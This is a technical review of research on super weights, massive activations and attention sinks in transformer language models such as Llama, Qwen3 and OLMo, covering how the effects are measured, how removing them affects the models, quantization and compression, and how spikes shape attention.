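Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, or 6,144 in total, and it uses eight per layer for each token. Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found that three of these experts, all in early layers, are essential to the model, and named them super experts. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that removing the three raised perplexity on WikiText-2 from 8.70 to 59.86 and ruined the model's reasoning, while removing randomly chosen other experts had a negligible effect.

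In the company blog post *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) asked whether zeroing just one of a super expert's millions of weights would be enough to break a model. He ran Yu and colleagues' search on every expert of several open mixture-of-experts models, looking for a value above 50 at both the input and the output of the same down-projection. All the models had candidates, but only Qwen3 stopped writing coherent text when he zeroed them. Qwen3's three super weights lie in the three super experts.

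Zeroing the super weights damaged Qwen3 less completely than Llama 7B. Qwen3 still scored above chance on 570 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. In chat, it often ended its reply immediately because the end-of-message marker had become much more likely. Wesel produced his printed examples of repeated symbols by raising the sampling temperature to 2.0, which makes unlikely tokens more frequent. Removing the super weights also reduced attention to the first token, unlike in the experiments of Yu and colleagues.

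Wesel suggests that how developers balance work between experts matters. Training penalizes the router for using some experts much more than others. Qwen3's developers calculate this penalty over the whole training batch, which allows more specialization than calculating it over small parts of the batch, as the other models' developers did. Wesel has not tested his suggestion because that would require training large models from scratch.

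His negative results depend on how he searched. Some candidates appeared only with the demonstration prompt from the original code and disappeared when he averaged over 100 varied prompts. In other cases, after he zeroed a candidate, the remaining spikes were at either the input or the output of a down-projection but never at both, so the search could not identify another candidate. He suspects those spikes come from a different part of the network.

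### The 2026 replication

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal experiment on ten models. The five models they tested using coordinates from the original search all collapsed. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, most with four options, so chance accuracy is about 25 percent.

| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | ARC-Easy |
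|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo 7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3 mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

OLMo 7B shows how much the choice of test matters. Its perplexity rose 4,400-fold, yet it still answered most of the questions correctly.

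For the other five models, Subramanian and colleagues had no super weight coordinates, so they zeroed the two largest entries they found in the down-projections. Perplexity and accuracy changed by only a fraction of a percent in Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and three newer Llama models (3.2 1B, 3.2 3B and 3.1 8B Instruct). The largest weights in Qwen2.5 1.5B reach 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo 1B, so size alone does not make a weight critical.

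They conclude that not all modern language models have super weights. Their experiment cannot establish this, because they selected weights in the newer models by size, which the original work had already shown to be the wrong criterion. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, a single hidden unit, number 1417, writes nearly all of the spike, according to Mao and colleagues, so the entries in that unit's column would be the obvious ones to test. Gemma 2 is the strongest candidate for a model without super weights, since Oh and colleagues found that it also tolerates the removal of its massive weights.

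The replication does settle one doubt about the single-prompt search, which is whether its result depends on the prompt. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 random passages through OLMo 1B and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes in the down-projections. Nine weights did so in every passage, and the next most frequent did so in 63 percent. The original list has only two super weights for this model. The other consistent weights may produce large values without being essential, but Subramanian and colleagues did not remove all nine one by one to check.

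### Training only the super weights

If a few weights matter so much, adjusting only those might be an efficient way to adapt a model to a new task. Subramanian and colleagues tried this with OLMo 1B and 7B on ARC-Easy, freezing all other parameters. The table gives the accuracy of OLMo 1B, which starts at 60.7 percent.

| Parameters trained | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked weights | 100 | 25.3% |
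| Top-ranked weights | 4,096 | 26.3% |
| Top-ranked weights and their neighbours in the matrix | about 36,900 | 25.6% |
| Random down-projection weights | 4,096 | 64.2% |
| LoRA on the down-projections | 1.31 million | 68.8% |
| LoRA on the attention matrices | 2.1 million | 66.9% |

LoRA freezes the original matrices, adds the product of two thin matrices to each, and trains only the thin ones, so every entry changes in a coordinated way. OLMo 7B also fell to chance when only top-ranked weights were trainable, and improved with LoRA on the attention matrices. The random weights show that sparse training itself was not the problem, though Subramanian and colleagues tried them only on OLMo 1B and with one random seed.

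It is less clear that the experiments trained super weights. OLMo 1B has two on the original list, but the smallest experiment trained 100 weights. According to the description of the experiments, these were the largest weights by magnitude, but according to a later passage, the training used the coordinates from the activation search. If the first description is right, nearly all the trained weights were merely large, and the replication had just shown that large weights need not be critical.

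Subramanian and colleagues propose a feedback loop for the collapse, in which a large weight produces a large activation, then a large gradient and a large update. Elsewhere in their theory, they argue that AdamW, the optimizer they used, makes updates smaller at exactly these positions, which is hard to reconcile with the loop. The trained weights changed by 8 percent on average and by 31 percent at most. Llama and Mistral models tolerated a somewhat larger super weight, so changes of this size in one or two super weights would not obviously wreck a model, but simultaneous changes in thousands of large weights might. Training only the two listed weights of OLMo 1B would show which explanation is right.

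### What low-rank compression loses

Zagitov and colleagues encountered super weights while working on compression. A common way to compress a matrix is to keep only its strongest singular directions, the input and output directions with the largest stretch factors. This gives the smallest possible total squared error for a given rank, the number of directions kept. Zagitov and colleagues applied this method to the down-projection that contains Llama 2 7B's super weight, entry [2533, 7890], and increased the rank step by step. The super weight returned to its original value only at a rank of at least 1,500, out of a possible 4,096.

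A short calculation shows why such a large entry can be so hard to keep. By itself, a lone entry of size $w$ in an otherwise empty matrix is one singular direction with stretch factor $w$. Random entries with standard deviation $\sigma$ in a matrix of 4,096 by 11,008 produce stretch factors up to about

$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{4096} + \sqrt{11008}\right) \approx 169\,\sigma$$

A super weight therefore has to be about 170 times the size of ordinary weights to stand out among the strongest directions. In OLMo 1B, the largest weights are about 58 times the size of their neighbours. Real matrices are not random, so the factor of 170 is only a rough guide, but it explains how a weight can be essential to the model yet barely affect the total squared error.

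Zagitov and colleagues then used a compression method that stores selected entries exactly and approximates the rest. The method recovered 95 percent of the original activation magnitude, and they treated the entries it stored exactly as the weights that matter. Recovering all of these weights from singular directions alone took almost the full rank. The curves looked the same when they repeated the analysis on the down-projection of a middle layer with no known super weight.

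They conclude from this that restoring the super weight is necessary but not sufficient to recover the activations. Their evidence that it is not sufficient is indirect, because they report no experiment that restores only the super weight in the compressed matrix and then measures the activations. The control layer supports the more general point that low-rank approximation also discards many important entries in ordinary layers. The closest direct test of sufficiency is still by Yu and colleagues, who restored the spike instead of the weight and recovered part of the accuracy.

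### Keeping them exact in quantized models

A single outlier weight makes quantization too coarse for the other weights, just as a spike does among the activations. If a block of weights lies between −0.05 and 0.05, the 16 levels of a 4-bit format are about 0.007 apart. If the block also contains a super weight of 2, the spacing grows to 0.14, and all the ordinary weights round to just two levels.

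Yu and colleagues remove the outlier before rounding and put it back afterwards. For activations, they replace the outlier with the median value, round everything to 8 bits, and restore the outlier at 16 bits. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2, and its last column gives the share of the loss from rounding that this method recovers.

| Model | 16-bit | Plain 8-bit rounding | Spike kept exact | Loss recovered |
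|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 5.68 | 5.83 | 5.74 | 60% |
| Llama 13B | 5.09 | 5.20 | 5.15 | 45% |
| Llama 30B | 4.10 | 4.32 | 4.22 | 45% |
| OLMo 1B | 10.12 | 10.79 | 10.23 | 84% |
| OLMo 7B | 7.51 | 8.70 | 7.80 | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.25 | 5.32 | 5.31 | 14% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.47 | 5.58 | 5.57 | 9% |

SmoothQuant, an established method that rescales every channel and needs sample text to find the scales, reached 5.71, 5.13 and 4.20 on the three first-generation Llama models. Leaving one weight unrounded comes close to these results without sample text. On Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, plain rounding does so little damage that there is hardly anything to recover.

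Wang and colleagues saw far more damage from 8-bit rounding in Llama 2 7B than Yu and colleagues did, probably because the two groups set the spacing between rounding levels differently. Yu and colleagues calculate the spacing separately for each token, so a spike makes only its own token's values coarse, whereas a single spacing for all tokens spreads the error over the whole text.

For 4-bit weights, Yu and colleagues clip all outliers, round, and then restore only the super weight at 16 bits. Setting the clipping threshold requires some text, for which they use 500 examples from WikiText-2. Developers usually round weights in small blocks of 64 or 128 numbers so that an outlier affects the rounding of few others, but the spacing between rounded values must be stored for each block. Larger blocks need less storage but reduce accuracy. With plain 4-bit rounding, Llama 7B scored 69.6 percent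 with blocks of 8 by 8 weights and 66.2 percent with blocks of 64 by 64. Accuracy fell more slowly with block size when the super weight was restored, though they describe the improvement in one place as slight.

Two established 4-bit quantization methods also protect super weights without specifically targeting them. AWQ scales up sensitive channels before rounding, which makes Llama 7B's super weight 12 times as large. SqueezeLLM stores the most extreme 0.05 percent of weights at 16 bits, and these always include the super weights. That is about 3.5 million weights in a seven-billion-parameter model, compared with the one to six that Yu and colleagues keep exact.

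## Why the values stay constant across layers and vanish near the end

In Llama 2 7B, the spikes that layer 2 writes stay nearly the same size until layer 30 and then disappear within about one layer. They persist mostly because a transformer adds each block's output to a running sum, but removing them requires a second set of unusual weights.

### The residual sum

Because every block only adds to the token's vector, the vector after block $l$ is the token's entry in the lookup table, $h_0$, plus all the outputs so far:

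$$h_l = h_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{l} F_j(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_{j-1}))$$

Nothing in this sum shrinks the older terms, so a spike stays until other blocks cancel it.

Many small additions could still shrink or grow the spike. Sun, Canziani and colleagues looked at each block's output separately and found that middle blocks typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike, or roughly 3 to 26 per block for a spike of 2,622. Llama 2 7B has 57 blocks between the one that writes the spike and the one that removes it. If each added 26 with the same sign, the total would be almost 1,500, and the spike would not stay nearly constant. Most additions must therefore be smaller than 26 or partly cancel one another.

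*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* reports that without residual connections, massive activations still emerge in early layers but largely stop propagating through the network. In this setup, each block's output replaces the vector instead of adding to it. The result supports the idea that residual connections preserve massive activations but have little to do with creating them.

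### Why middle blocks add so little

Because RMSNorm keeps only a vector's direction, it makes the two spike tokens of Llama 2 7B almost identical. If we ignore the other channels, one token's spikes go from 2,622 and 1,547 to 55.1 and 32.5, and the other's go from 802 and 477 to 55.0 and 32.7.

Measurements confirm that the vectors of spike tokens point in nearly the same direction. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that these vectors varied before the step-up block but had cosine similarities close to 1 after it. Wang and colleagues found an average angle of about 3 degrees between them in the same model, which is typical. In seven other models, the average ranged from 1.0 degrees in Qwen2.5 1.5B to 8.0 degrees in Pythia 160M.

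A feed-forward block computes its output from the token's normalized vector alone, so we can infer that it returns nearly the same output for every spike token. The same applies to an attention block at the first token, which can attend only to itself. The inference is weaker for a full stop in the middle of a text, because its attention output also depends on earlier tokens.

This reasoning explains why the outputs are alike, but not why measurements find them to be small. The weights partly explain the small size, since in Llama 2 7B only the step-up and step-down blocks have the abnormally large coefficients that write to the spike channels. None of these experiments shows why the middle blocks don't develop such coefficients during training.

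The size of the spike also keeps the vector's direction nearly constant. Adding a vector of length 10 to one of length 3,044 turns it by at most 0.2 degrees. An ordinary token's vector averages about 47 in length after layer 2, according to Wang and colleagues, so the same addition could turn it by 12 degrees. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* makes the related point that a channel can grow very large without much effect on what the next block computes. Later blocks can therefore keep receiving the same input even if the level of the plateau is not exact.

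### The blocks that remove the spike

Near the end of the network, one or more blocks write values of about the same magnitude as the spikes, but with the opposite sign, into the same channels. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call them step-down blocks. The table gives their positions, with layers counted from one.

| Model | Blocks in the model | Step-down blocks | Type and layer |
|---|---|---|---|
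| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 62 | feed-forward, 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 78, 79 | feed-forward, 39; attention, 40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64 | 64 | feed-forward, 32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 54, 55 | feed-forward, 27; attention, 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 90, 92, 94, 95 | feed-forward, 45 to 47; attention, 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 70, 72 | feed-forward, 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 79 | attention, 40 |

The feed-forward step-down block of Llama 2 7B works like its step-up block. SiLU leaves the spike tokens' gate products almost unchanged, so the output is close to a quadratic form. The weights give this output the opposite sign from the step-up block's.

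Unlike the step-up blocks, some step-down blocks are attention blocks. They help cancel the spike in four of the seven models, and in Qwen3 14B an attention block cancels it alone. The quadratic account does not cover these cases, because an attention block applies only a fixed linear map to the first token. In the heads that cancel the spike, later tokens must also give the spike token little attention, or they would receive the same large opposite values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues do not examine these heads.

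Wang and colleagues explain the removal with eigenvalues. They approximate a whole layer by a matrix $I + R$, where $I$ passes the vector through unchanged and $R$ stands for everything the layer adds. If $x$ is a spike token's vector and the layer removes the spike, then

$$(I + R)\,x \approx 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R\,x \approx -x$$

This makes $x$ an eigenvector of $R$ with a negative eigenvalue. They computed the eigenvectors for every layer of Llama 2 7B from the weights and compared them with the average direction of the spike tokens. In layer 31, one eigenvector was close to that direction and had a relatively large negative eigenvalue. Layer 31 matches block 62 in the table and the end of the plateau after layer 30. They also conclude that a step-down layer will not create a spike on a token that has none.

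By this equation the eigenvalue should be −1. However, the approximation keeps RMSNorm's learned gains but omits the division by the vector's root mean square. The root mean square is about 48 (3,044 divided by 64) for the token with the stronger spikes, so the matrix would need an eigenvalue of about −48 to cancel the spike in the real layer. It would need about −15 for the token with the weaker spikes, and one matrix cannot have both eigenvalues for the same direction.

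The real block has the same problem. Its normalized input is almost the same for both tokens, but it has to subtract about three times as much from one as from the other. Subtracting 2,622 from 802 would leave −1,820. The block may distinguish the tokens by their ordinary channels, which make up a larger share of the weaker token's normalized vector, or later blocks may correct the error. Neither group addresses this.

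### Why the spike has to go before the prediction

If a spike remained at the final normalization, it would make up nearly all of the vector the model uses to score the vocabulary. At a vector length of 3,044, normalization would shrink a value of 1 in an ordinary channel to 0.02. Every spike token would then produce nearly the same scores, so the model would make about the same prediction after a full stop regardless of the preceding sentence.

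This explanation follows from the formulas, but neither Sun, Canziani and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested it by disabling only the step-down blocks. In the closest experiment, Wang and colleagues removed the trigger direction, after which the model wrote random text and its final outputs had an abnormal scale. The spikes never formed in that experiment, so it does not show what would happen if a spike stayed to the end.

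Some models also seem to work with large values at the end. Owen and colleagues found that the largest values in Gemma 7B jump at the last layer. Shi and colleagues report, without explanation, that the first token of Qwen3 4B has massive activations again in the last two layers. In the related Qwen3 8B, the step-down blocks are in the last two layers. A block output that cancels a spike is as large as the spike, so it would look like a new spike in a plot of block outputs. This might explain the observation in Qwen3 4B, but Shi and colleagues do not give the signs of the values.

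The model removes the massive values so late that few blocks can process the token afterwards. In Llama 3 8B, the step-down block is the last block, so no block receives the restored vector. Middle blocks add nearly the same amounts to every spike token, so any differences between these tokens at the end must come mainly from the first few and last few blocks.

### Constant across layers and constant across texts

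A spike keeps its size from layer to layer while the model processes one text. Spikes also have nearly the same size in different texts, as Sun, Chen and colleagues found over 100 sequences.

| Model | Position | Mean | Standard deviation | Deviation relative to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | largest | 2,556.8 | 141.0 | 5.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | second largest | −1,507.0 | 83.0 | 5.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | largest | −1,277.5 | 14.6 | 1.1% |
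| Llama 2 13B | second largest | −787.8 | 8.0 | 1.0% |

For comparison, a value at the top 1 percent of magnitudes in Llama 2 7B averaged −0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Within each model, the two spikes vary by nearly the same percentage, as expected if their ratio is fixed. The 13B model may vary less because its spikes occur only on the first token, whose vector does not depend on the rest of the text. In the 7B model, the largest spike is probably on the first full stop or line break, whose vector can depend on the text before it.

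A spike's size is constant across layers and across texts for different reasons. It stays the same across layers because the residual stream is a sum and the middle blocks add little to the spike. It is the same across texts because the token reaches the step-up block with nearly the same component along the trigger direction each time. One can occur without the other, since a value could vary from text to text and still pass unchanged through the middle layers.

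Wang and colleagues measured angles between vectors from all layers and texts at once, so their results don't separate similarity across layers from similarity across texts. Shi and colleagues examined the two separately in Qwen3 4B. After layer 7, the length of the first token's vector stayed stable through the middle layers, and the vector's pattern across channels changed little. The cosine similarity between first-token vectors from different inputs also stayed nearly the same from layer to layer. Qwen3 adds no beginning-of-sequence marker, so the shared direction does not simply come from starting every text with the same token.

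### Masking channels of the spike token

Shi and colleagues regard this constancy as a limitation. They argue that attention cannot adapt as well to different texts if the first token always supplies nearly the same input. Their method, WeMask, is meant to make the direction of that input less fixed. In each layer after the spike emerges, it ranks the channels by the size of their gains in the RMSNorm before attention, then sets a chosen share of the highest-ranked channels to zero in the first token's input to attention. It does not zero these channels in the residual stream.

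They tested the method on a fine-tuned Qwen3 4B, adding the mask either only when running the model or during fine-tuning as well. The table gives average percent accuracy on five tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Channels masked | Mask added after fine-tuning | Mask used during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.43 | 64.43 |
| 10% | 64.91 | 64.92 |
| 30% | 64.88 | 64.73 |
| 50% | 64.74 | 64.76 |
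| 70% | 64.63 | 64.88 |
| 100% | 37.89 | 62.24 |

The gains of up to half a point are small. On ARC-Challenge (1,172 school science questions), the best improvement raised accuracy from 86.69 to 87.54 percent, or ten more correct answers. Gains were larger on some other tasks, where Shi and colleagues masked only one layer when running the model. Accuracy on GSM8K, which contains school math problems, rose from 20.3 to 22.1 percent. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, the score rose from 66.2 to 74.0 with 70 percent of channels masked.

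The method did not always help. Adding the mask to a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lowered accuracy on all five tests, though by less than one point each. The starting layer may be part of the reason. Shi and colleagues say the spike emerges in layer 7 of this model and layer 6 of its base version, but Oh and colleagues found that it emerges in layer 2 of Llama 3 8B. If it also emerges in layer 2 of Llama 3.1, the mask started several layers late.

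Choosing channels by other criteria sharply reduced accuracy on ARC-Challenge. Masking random channels lowered it to 57.5 percent, and masking those with the largest activations, which removes the spike channels first, lowered it to 29.1 percent, close to guessing. WeMask, which leaves the channels with the smallest gains alone, kept accuracy intact even at 70 percent masking, so the spike channels are probably among those it spares. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* also describes reduced gains in large channels, though in other models. If WeMask does spare the spike channels, it is less clear how it loosens a direction that they determine, though Shi and colleagues do show that it reduces the first token's share of attention.

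Shi and colleagues conclude that weakening the attention sink works better than removing it. Masking all the channels of the first token was far worse than masking some, although fine-tuning with the full mask recovered most of the loss. They also compared WeMask with gated attention, which lets the model scale down attention's output and prevents sinks when used from the start of training, but they added the gates only during fine-tuning. Averaged over five tests, Qwen3 4B scored 69.8 percent with gates, 73.2 with ordinary fine-tuning and 73.7 with WeMask. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 71.4, 77.8 and 78.5.

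XSTest is an exception because its best score, 79.8, came from masking every channel in the one layer. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that adding gates late may disrupt what the model has already learned. The comparison therefore supports keeping a weaker sink in a model that already relies on one, but it does not show that a model trained without sinks would perform worse.

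## How the spike draws attention to its token

An attention head computes its queries and keys from vectors normalized by RMSNorm, so a spike can affect attention only through the normalized vectors. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block of layer 2 produces the spike, and the attention block of layer 3 is the first to receive vectors that contain it.

### The normalized vector of a spike token

In the measurements by Sun, Chen and colleagues, the two largest activations in Llama 2 7B average 2,557 and −1,507. These two values alone give the token's vector a length of

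$$\sqrt{2557^2 + 1507^2} \approx 2{,}968$$

RMSNorm divides every channel by 46.4, which is this length over 64. The spikes become 55.1 and −32.5, and a value of 0.5 in another channel becomes 0.011. An ordinary token's vector has a length of about 47 after layer 2, so RMSNorm would turn the same 0.5 into 0.68, which is about 60 times as large.

If the spike token's other 4,094 channels also have a combined length of about 47, normalization reduces that to about 1, in a vector of length 64. Sun, Canziani and colleagues therefore approximate the normalized vector using only its spike channels. Because the ratio between the spikes is fixed, this vector is nearly the same for every spike token.

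Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in layer 3 of Llama 2 7B, the normalized vectors of the first token and the first full stop each had two entries that stood out from zero. They found the same effect in Phi-2, which uses the older LayerNorm. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, but with Llama's two spikes that mean would be only about 0.26, so subtracting it would change almost nothing.

Beyond a certain size, a larger spike makes little difference because the vector already points almost entirely in the spike's direction. If the other channels have a combined length of 47, a spike of length 470 leaves the vector 5.7 degrees from the pure spike direction, and one of length 2,968 leaves it 0.9 degrees away. A model that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, fits this. Its largest activation was 12,275, compared with 3,818 with weight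 decay, but its sink ratio was lower, at 33.8 percent compared with 46.0 percent.

### A key built from two rows

A head's key matrix has one row of 128 numbers for each channel of the residual stream. A token's key is the sum of these rows, each multiplied by the token's normalized value in that channel. For a spike token in Llama 2 7B, only two rows contribute much:

$$k^* \approx 55\,w_a - 32.5\,w_b$$

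Here $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the rows for the channels with the positive and the negative spike. RMSNorm's learned gains multiply the two numbers by fixed factors, which does not affect the argument. The two numbers hardly change between texts, so $k^*$ hardly changes either. An ordinary token's key mixes all 4,096 rows in proportions that depend on the token. In Llama 3 8B, which has three spike channels, the fixed key combines three rows.

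Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that the keys of spike tokens typically occupy only one or two of the head's 128 dimensions. Shi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from Qwen3 4B, where the first token's vector keeps its direction across inputs. They describe the resulting key as a fixed reference point for attention.

The formula also suggests why training can place $k^*$ so freely. Ordinary tokens don't have unusually large values in the spike channels, so $w_a$ and $w_b$ have little influence on their keys. Small adjustments to these two rows during training can therefore move $k^*$ while leaving the other keys almost unchanged. For example, adding 0.01 to one entry of $w_a$ changes the corresponding entry of $k^*$ by 0.55.

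### How a head's queries come to match the key

If we leave out the rotation by position, the score that a later token $t$ gives to the spike token is

$$s_t = \frac{q_t \cdot k^*}{\sqrt{128}} = \tilde h_t \cdot m, \qquad m = \frac{W_Q\,k^*}{\sqrt{128}}$$

where $W_Q$ is the head's query matrix, also with one row per channel, and $\tilde h_t$ is the later token's normalized vector. Since $k^*$ is fixed, $m$ is a fixed direction too. The score depends only on how far the later token's vector points along $m$. If most vectors have a component in that direction, the spike token gets a high score by default. A token whose vector points away from $m$ gives it a low score, which leaves more attention for other tokens.

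Training can find such a direction easily because the spike token's key, $k^*$, is the same in every text. Whenever more attention to the spike token would reduce the training error, the update moves the queries towards $k^*$, and these updates add up. An ordinary token's key differs from text to text, so the updates would point in many directions.

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ran 20,000 web texts through several models and compared the texts with the strongest and weakest attention to the beginning-of-sequence marker. In Pythia 410M, the difference in attention was concentrated in the middle and last layers. The marker's key is fixed because its vector doesn't depend on the text that follows, so the difference must come from the queries and the keys of other tokens.

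The rotation complicates this account, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues leave it out of their derivation. The first token's key does not turn, because its position index is zero, but a later token's query turns by an angle that grows with its position. Llama models rotate the 128 entries in pairs, each at its own speed. In Llama 2, the slowest pair turns by about 7 degrees per 1,000 tokens. A head could keep its queries matched to $k^*$ over long distances if the match relied mainly on the slow pairs. This would be a natural solution, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues do not test whether heads use it.

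### The measured scores

Sun, Chen and colleagues measured the attention scores before the softmax (often called logits) on the opening of a multiple-choice question about machine learning, averaging them over all heads in a layer. In Llama 2 7B, the scores for the two spike tokens are slightly positive, while most of the others are negative. This pattern begins in layer 3, once the spikes are present, and continues through layer 31, the last layer whose attention block receives them.

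Attention also concentrates on spike tokens in Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-2. In the 70B model, the spikes form in layer 9. When the model processed a copyright notice, attention in layers 10, 40 and 60 concentrated on the first token and on the "2" in "2024", both of which had spikes. The concentration therefore follows the spikes and not only the first position.

Attention depends only on the gap between the spike token's score and the others, not on the signs of the scores, because adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged.

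The strength of the sink also depends on whether other tokens can attend to the spike token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the sink on the first token in OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B strengthens and weakens from layer to layer. They suggest this happens because the model alternates between layers with full attention and layers in which a token can attend only to nearby tokens.

### Heads with a sink and heads without one

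An average over heads hides the differences between them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared the queries and keys of a typical head with a sink and a typical head without one. They plotted them with t-SNE, which places vectors on a plane so that similar ones tend to lie close together. In the head with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lay closer to the keys of spike tokens than to those of ordinary tokens. In the other head, the two groups of keys were about equally far from the queries.

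The plots illustrate the explanation but are weak evidence for it. They show one head of each kind, t-SNE distorts distances, and the softmax depends on dot products, not distances.

Varying the size of the heads provides a better test. If a sink needs a key that stands apart from all the others, heads with very few entries per key should have trouble forming sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models that divided a fixed total of 4,096 entries among different numbers of heads.

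| Entries per query and key | Heads | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 512 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
| 16 | 256 | 30.8% | 1,750 |
| 32 | 128 | 41.1% | 1,916 |
| 64 | 64 | 44.1% | 2,523 |
| 128 | 32 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 256 | 16 | 52.1% | 3,429 |

Sinks became more common as the heads grew larger. Models with small heads also had smaller spikes, but that probably isn't why they had fewer sinks. If the other channels are about as large as in Llama 2 7B, a spike of 1,205 dominates the normalized vector, so the spike token would still have had a nearly fixed key. The result fits the idea that small heads have too few dimensions to separate this key from the rest. Perplexity also improved with head size, from 10.7 at 8 entries to 10.1 at 128, so part of the increase in sinks may come from better training.

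### From a score gap to a share of attention

The softmax turns a moderate gap into a large share. Suppose a token can attend to one spike token and 1,000 other tokens, and the spike token's score is 8 higher than the score of each of the others. Its share is

$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + 1000} = \frac{2981}{3981} \approx 0.75$$

If all scores were equal, the token would receive 0.1 percent of the attention. A gap of 4 between its score and the others raises this to 5 percent, a gap of 6 to 29 percent, and a gap of 10 to 96 percent. The sink ratio's threshold of 0.3 corresponds to a gap of about 6 at this length. Because the head divides dot products by $\sqrt{128}$, or about 11.3, a gap of 8 requires the dot products to differ by about 90.

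The gap must also grow with the number of competing tokens. If there are ten times as many, it must increase by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, to keep the share of attention the same. This is one reason the sink ratio tends to fall as sequences get longer, a trend Gu and colleagues observed.

A head can still attend to other tokens when the spike token scores high. If one of the 1,000 other tokens has the same score as the spike token, each of the two receives about 43 percent of the attention. In Llama 2 7B, that second token may be the other spike token, whose key is nearly identical.

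Shi and colleagues argue that sinks result from the first token's vector collapsing into a fixed direction, whereas earlier work attributed them to the softmax. The two explanations cover different parts of the process. The softmax forces every head to distribute all of its attention, and the fixed key makes it easy for heads to direct that attention to the spike token. The share of attention the spike token receives then determines how much of its value vector, which is also nearly constant, the head passes to the later token.

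### Removing the spike from Llama 3 8B

The observations so far show that spikes and sinks occur together. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested whether one depends on the other by changing the model while it ran. In a layer where the spike arises, they left out the feed-forward block's output for the beginning-of-sequence marker and kept everything else. The marker's vector after the layer was then

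$$x_{\text{after}} = x_{\text{before}} + \mathrm{Attn}(x_{\text{before}})$$

The feed-forward block still worked normally on all other tokens. The effect was measured with the sink rate, Gu and colleagues' sink ratio for a single layer.

In the unchanged Llama 3 8B, the sink rate is between 0.85 and 1.0 once the spike has formed. Removing the first layer's feed-forward output kept the sink rate at zero throughout the network. The marker's vector, normally hundreds of times longer than the other tokens' vectors, stayed at most twice as long. The entropy of the token vectors, which measures how evenly they spread over different directions, normally drops to 0.02 bits but stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits without the spike.

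This is strong evidence that the sinks of this trained model depend on what the feed-forward block does to the first token. It is less certain that the removed output was the spike itself, because Oh and colleagues trace the spike in Llama 3 8B to the feed-forward block of layer 2, one layer later than the block in this experiment. Both results can be right if the first block's output helps to turn the marker's vector towards the trigger direction, in which case the experiment would have prevented the spike indirectly. Consistent with this, Peng and colleagues found that the first layer already marks first tokens in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B.

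### Models with less clear results

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran similar experiments on Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M, in which the spike grows in more than one stage. They had to remove the feed-forward output in layers 4 and 5 of Qwen2 7B, and in layers 1, 6, 7 and 8 of Pythia 410M (counting from one), because removing a single stage only partly restored the entropy. They also mention that sinks sometimes persisted after the entropy recovered, which the spike alone does not explain.

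For Pythia 410M, they also capped the largest value in the marker's vector at different limits. This tests the effect of the spike's size more directly because it leaves the rest of the block's output in place. As the limit fell, sinks generally weakened, but less predictably than the entropy rose. We would expect normalization to produce a gradual effect, since capping a spike matters little until the other channels begin to make up a substantial part of the vector.

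The correlations across layers show the same difference. In six models from five families, they correlated the change in the marker's vector length at each layer with the change in entropy at the same layer and the change in sink rate one layer later. The correlation was −0.9 for entropy but only 0.58 for sink rate, where the standard deviation between models was 0.25. They attribute the weaker correlation partly to Llama 3 8B, where the marker's vector is very long in nearly all layers and so its length changes little.

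Vector length is also an imperfect measure of the spike. In Gemma 7B, the marker's vector is long from the start, and the difference in length grows because the other tokens' vectors shrink. RMSNorm removes these length differences before attention, so they can't raise the marker's score by themselves. The score depends instead on whether a few channels dominate the marker's vector.

Two other experiments suggest that some attention to the first token does not need the spike. In Mao and colleagues' intervention on Llama 3.2 1B, the first token still received about 46 percent of the attention without massive activations. Part of that share is due to short texts, since evenly spread attention in a ten-token sentence would give the first token 29 percent on average. In Qwen3 4B, Shi and colleagues saw a sink in layer 7, whose attention block runs before the feed-forward block that writes the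 spike. They suggest that the first token's vector already had a fairly fixed direction by then. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, however, found that heads in Bloom 1.7B and Qwen2 7B did not concentrate on the marker until the spike appeared.

### A trained model and a model in training

All of these interventions change an already trained model. Training fitted the queries of Llama 3 8B to the key that its spike produces. Removing the spike changes the marker's key, and the heads were not trained to give the new key a high score. The sink would therefore disappear even if training could have fitted the queries to some other key just as well.

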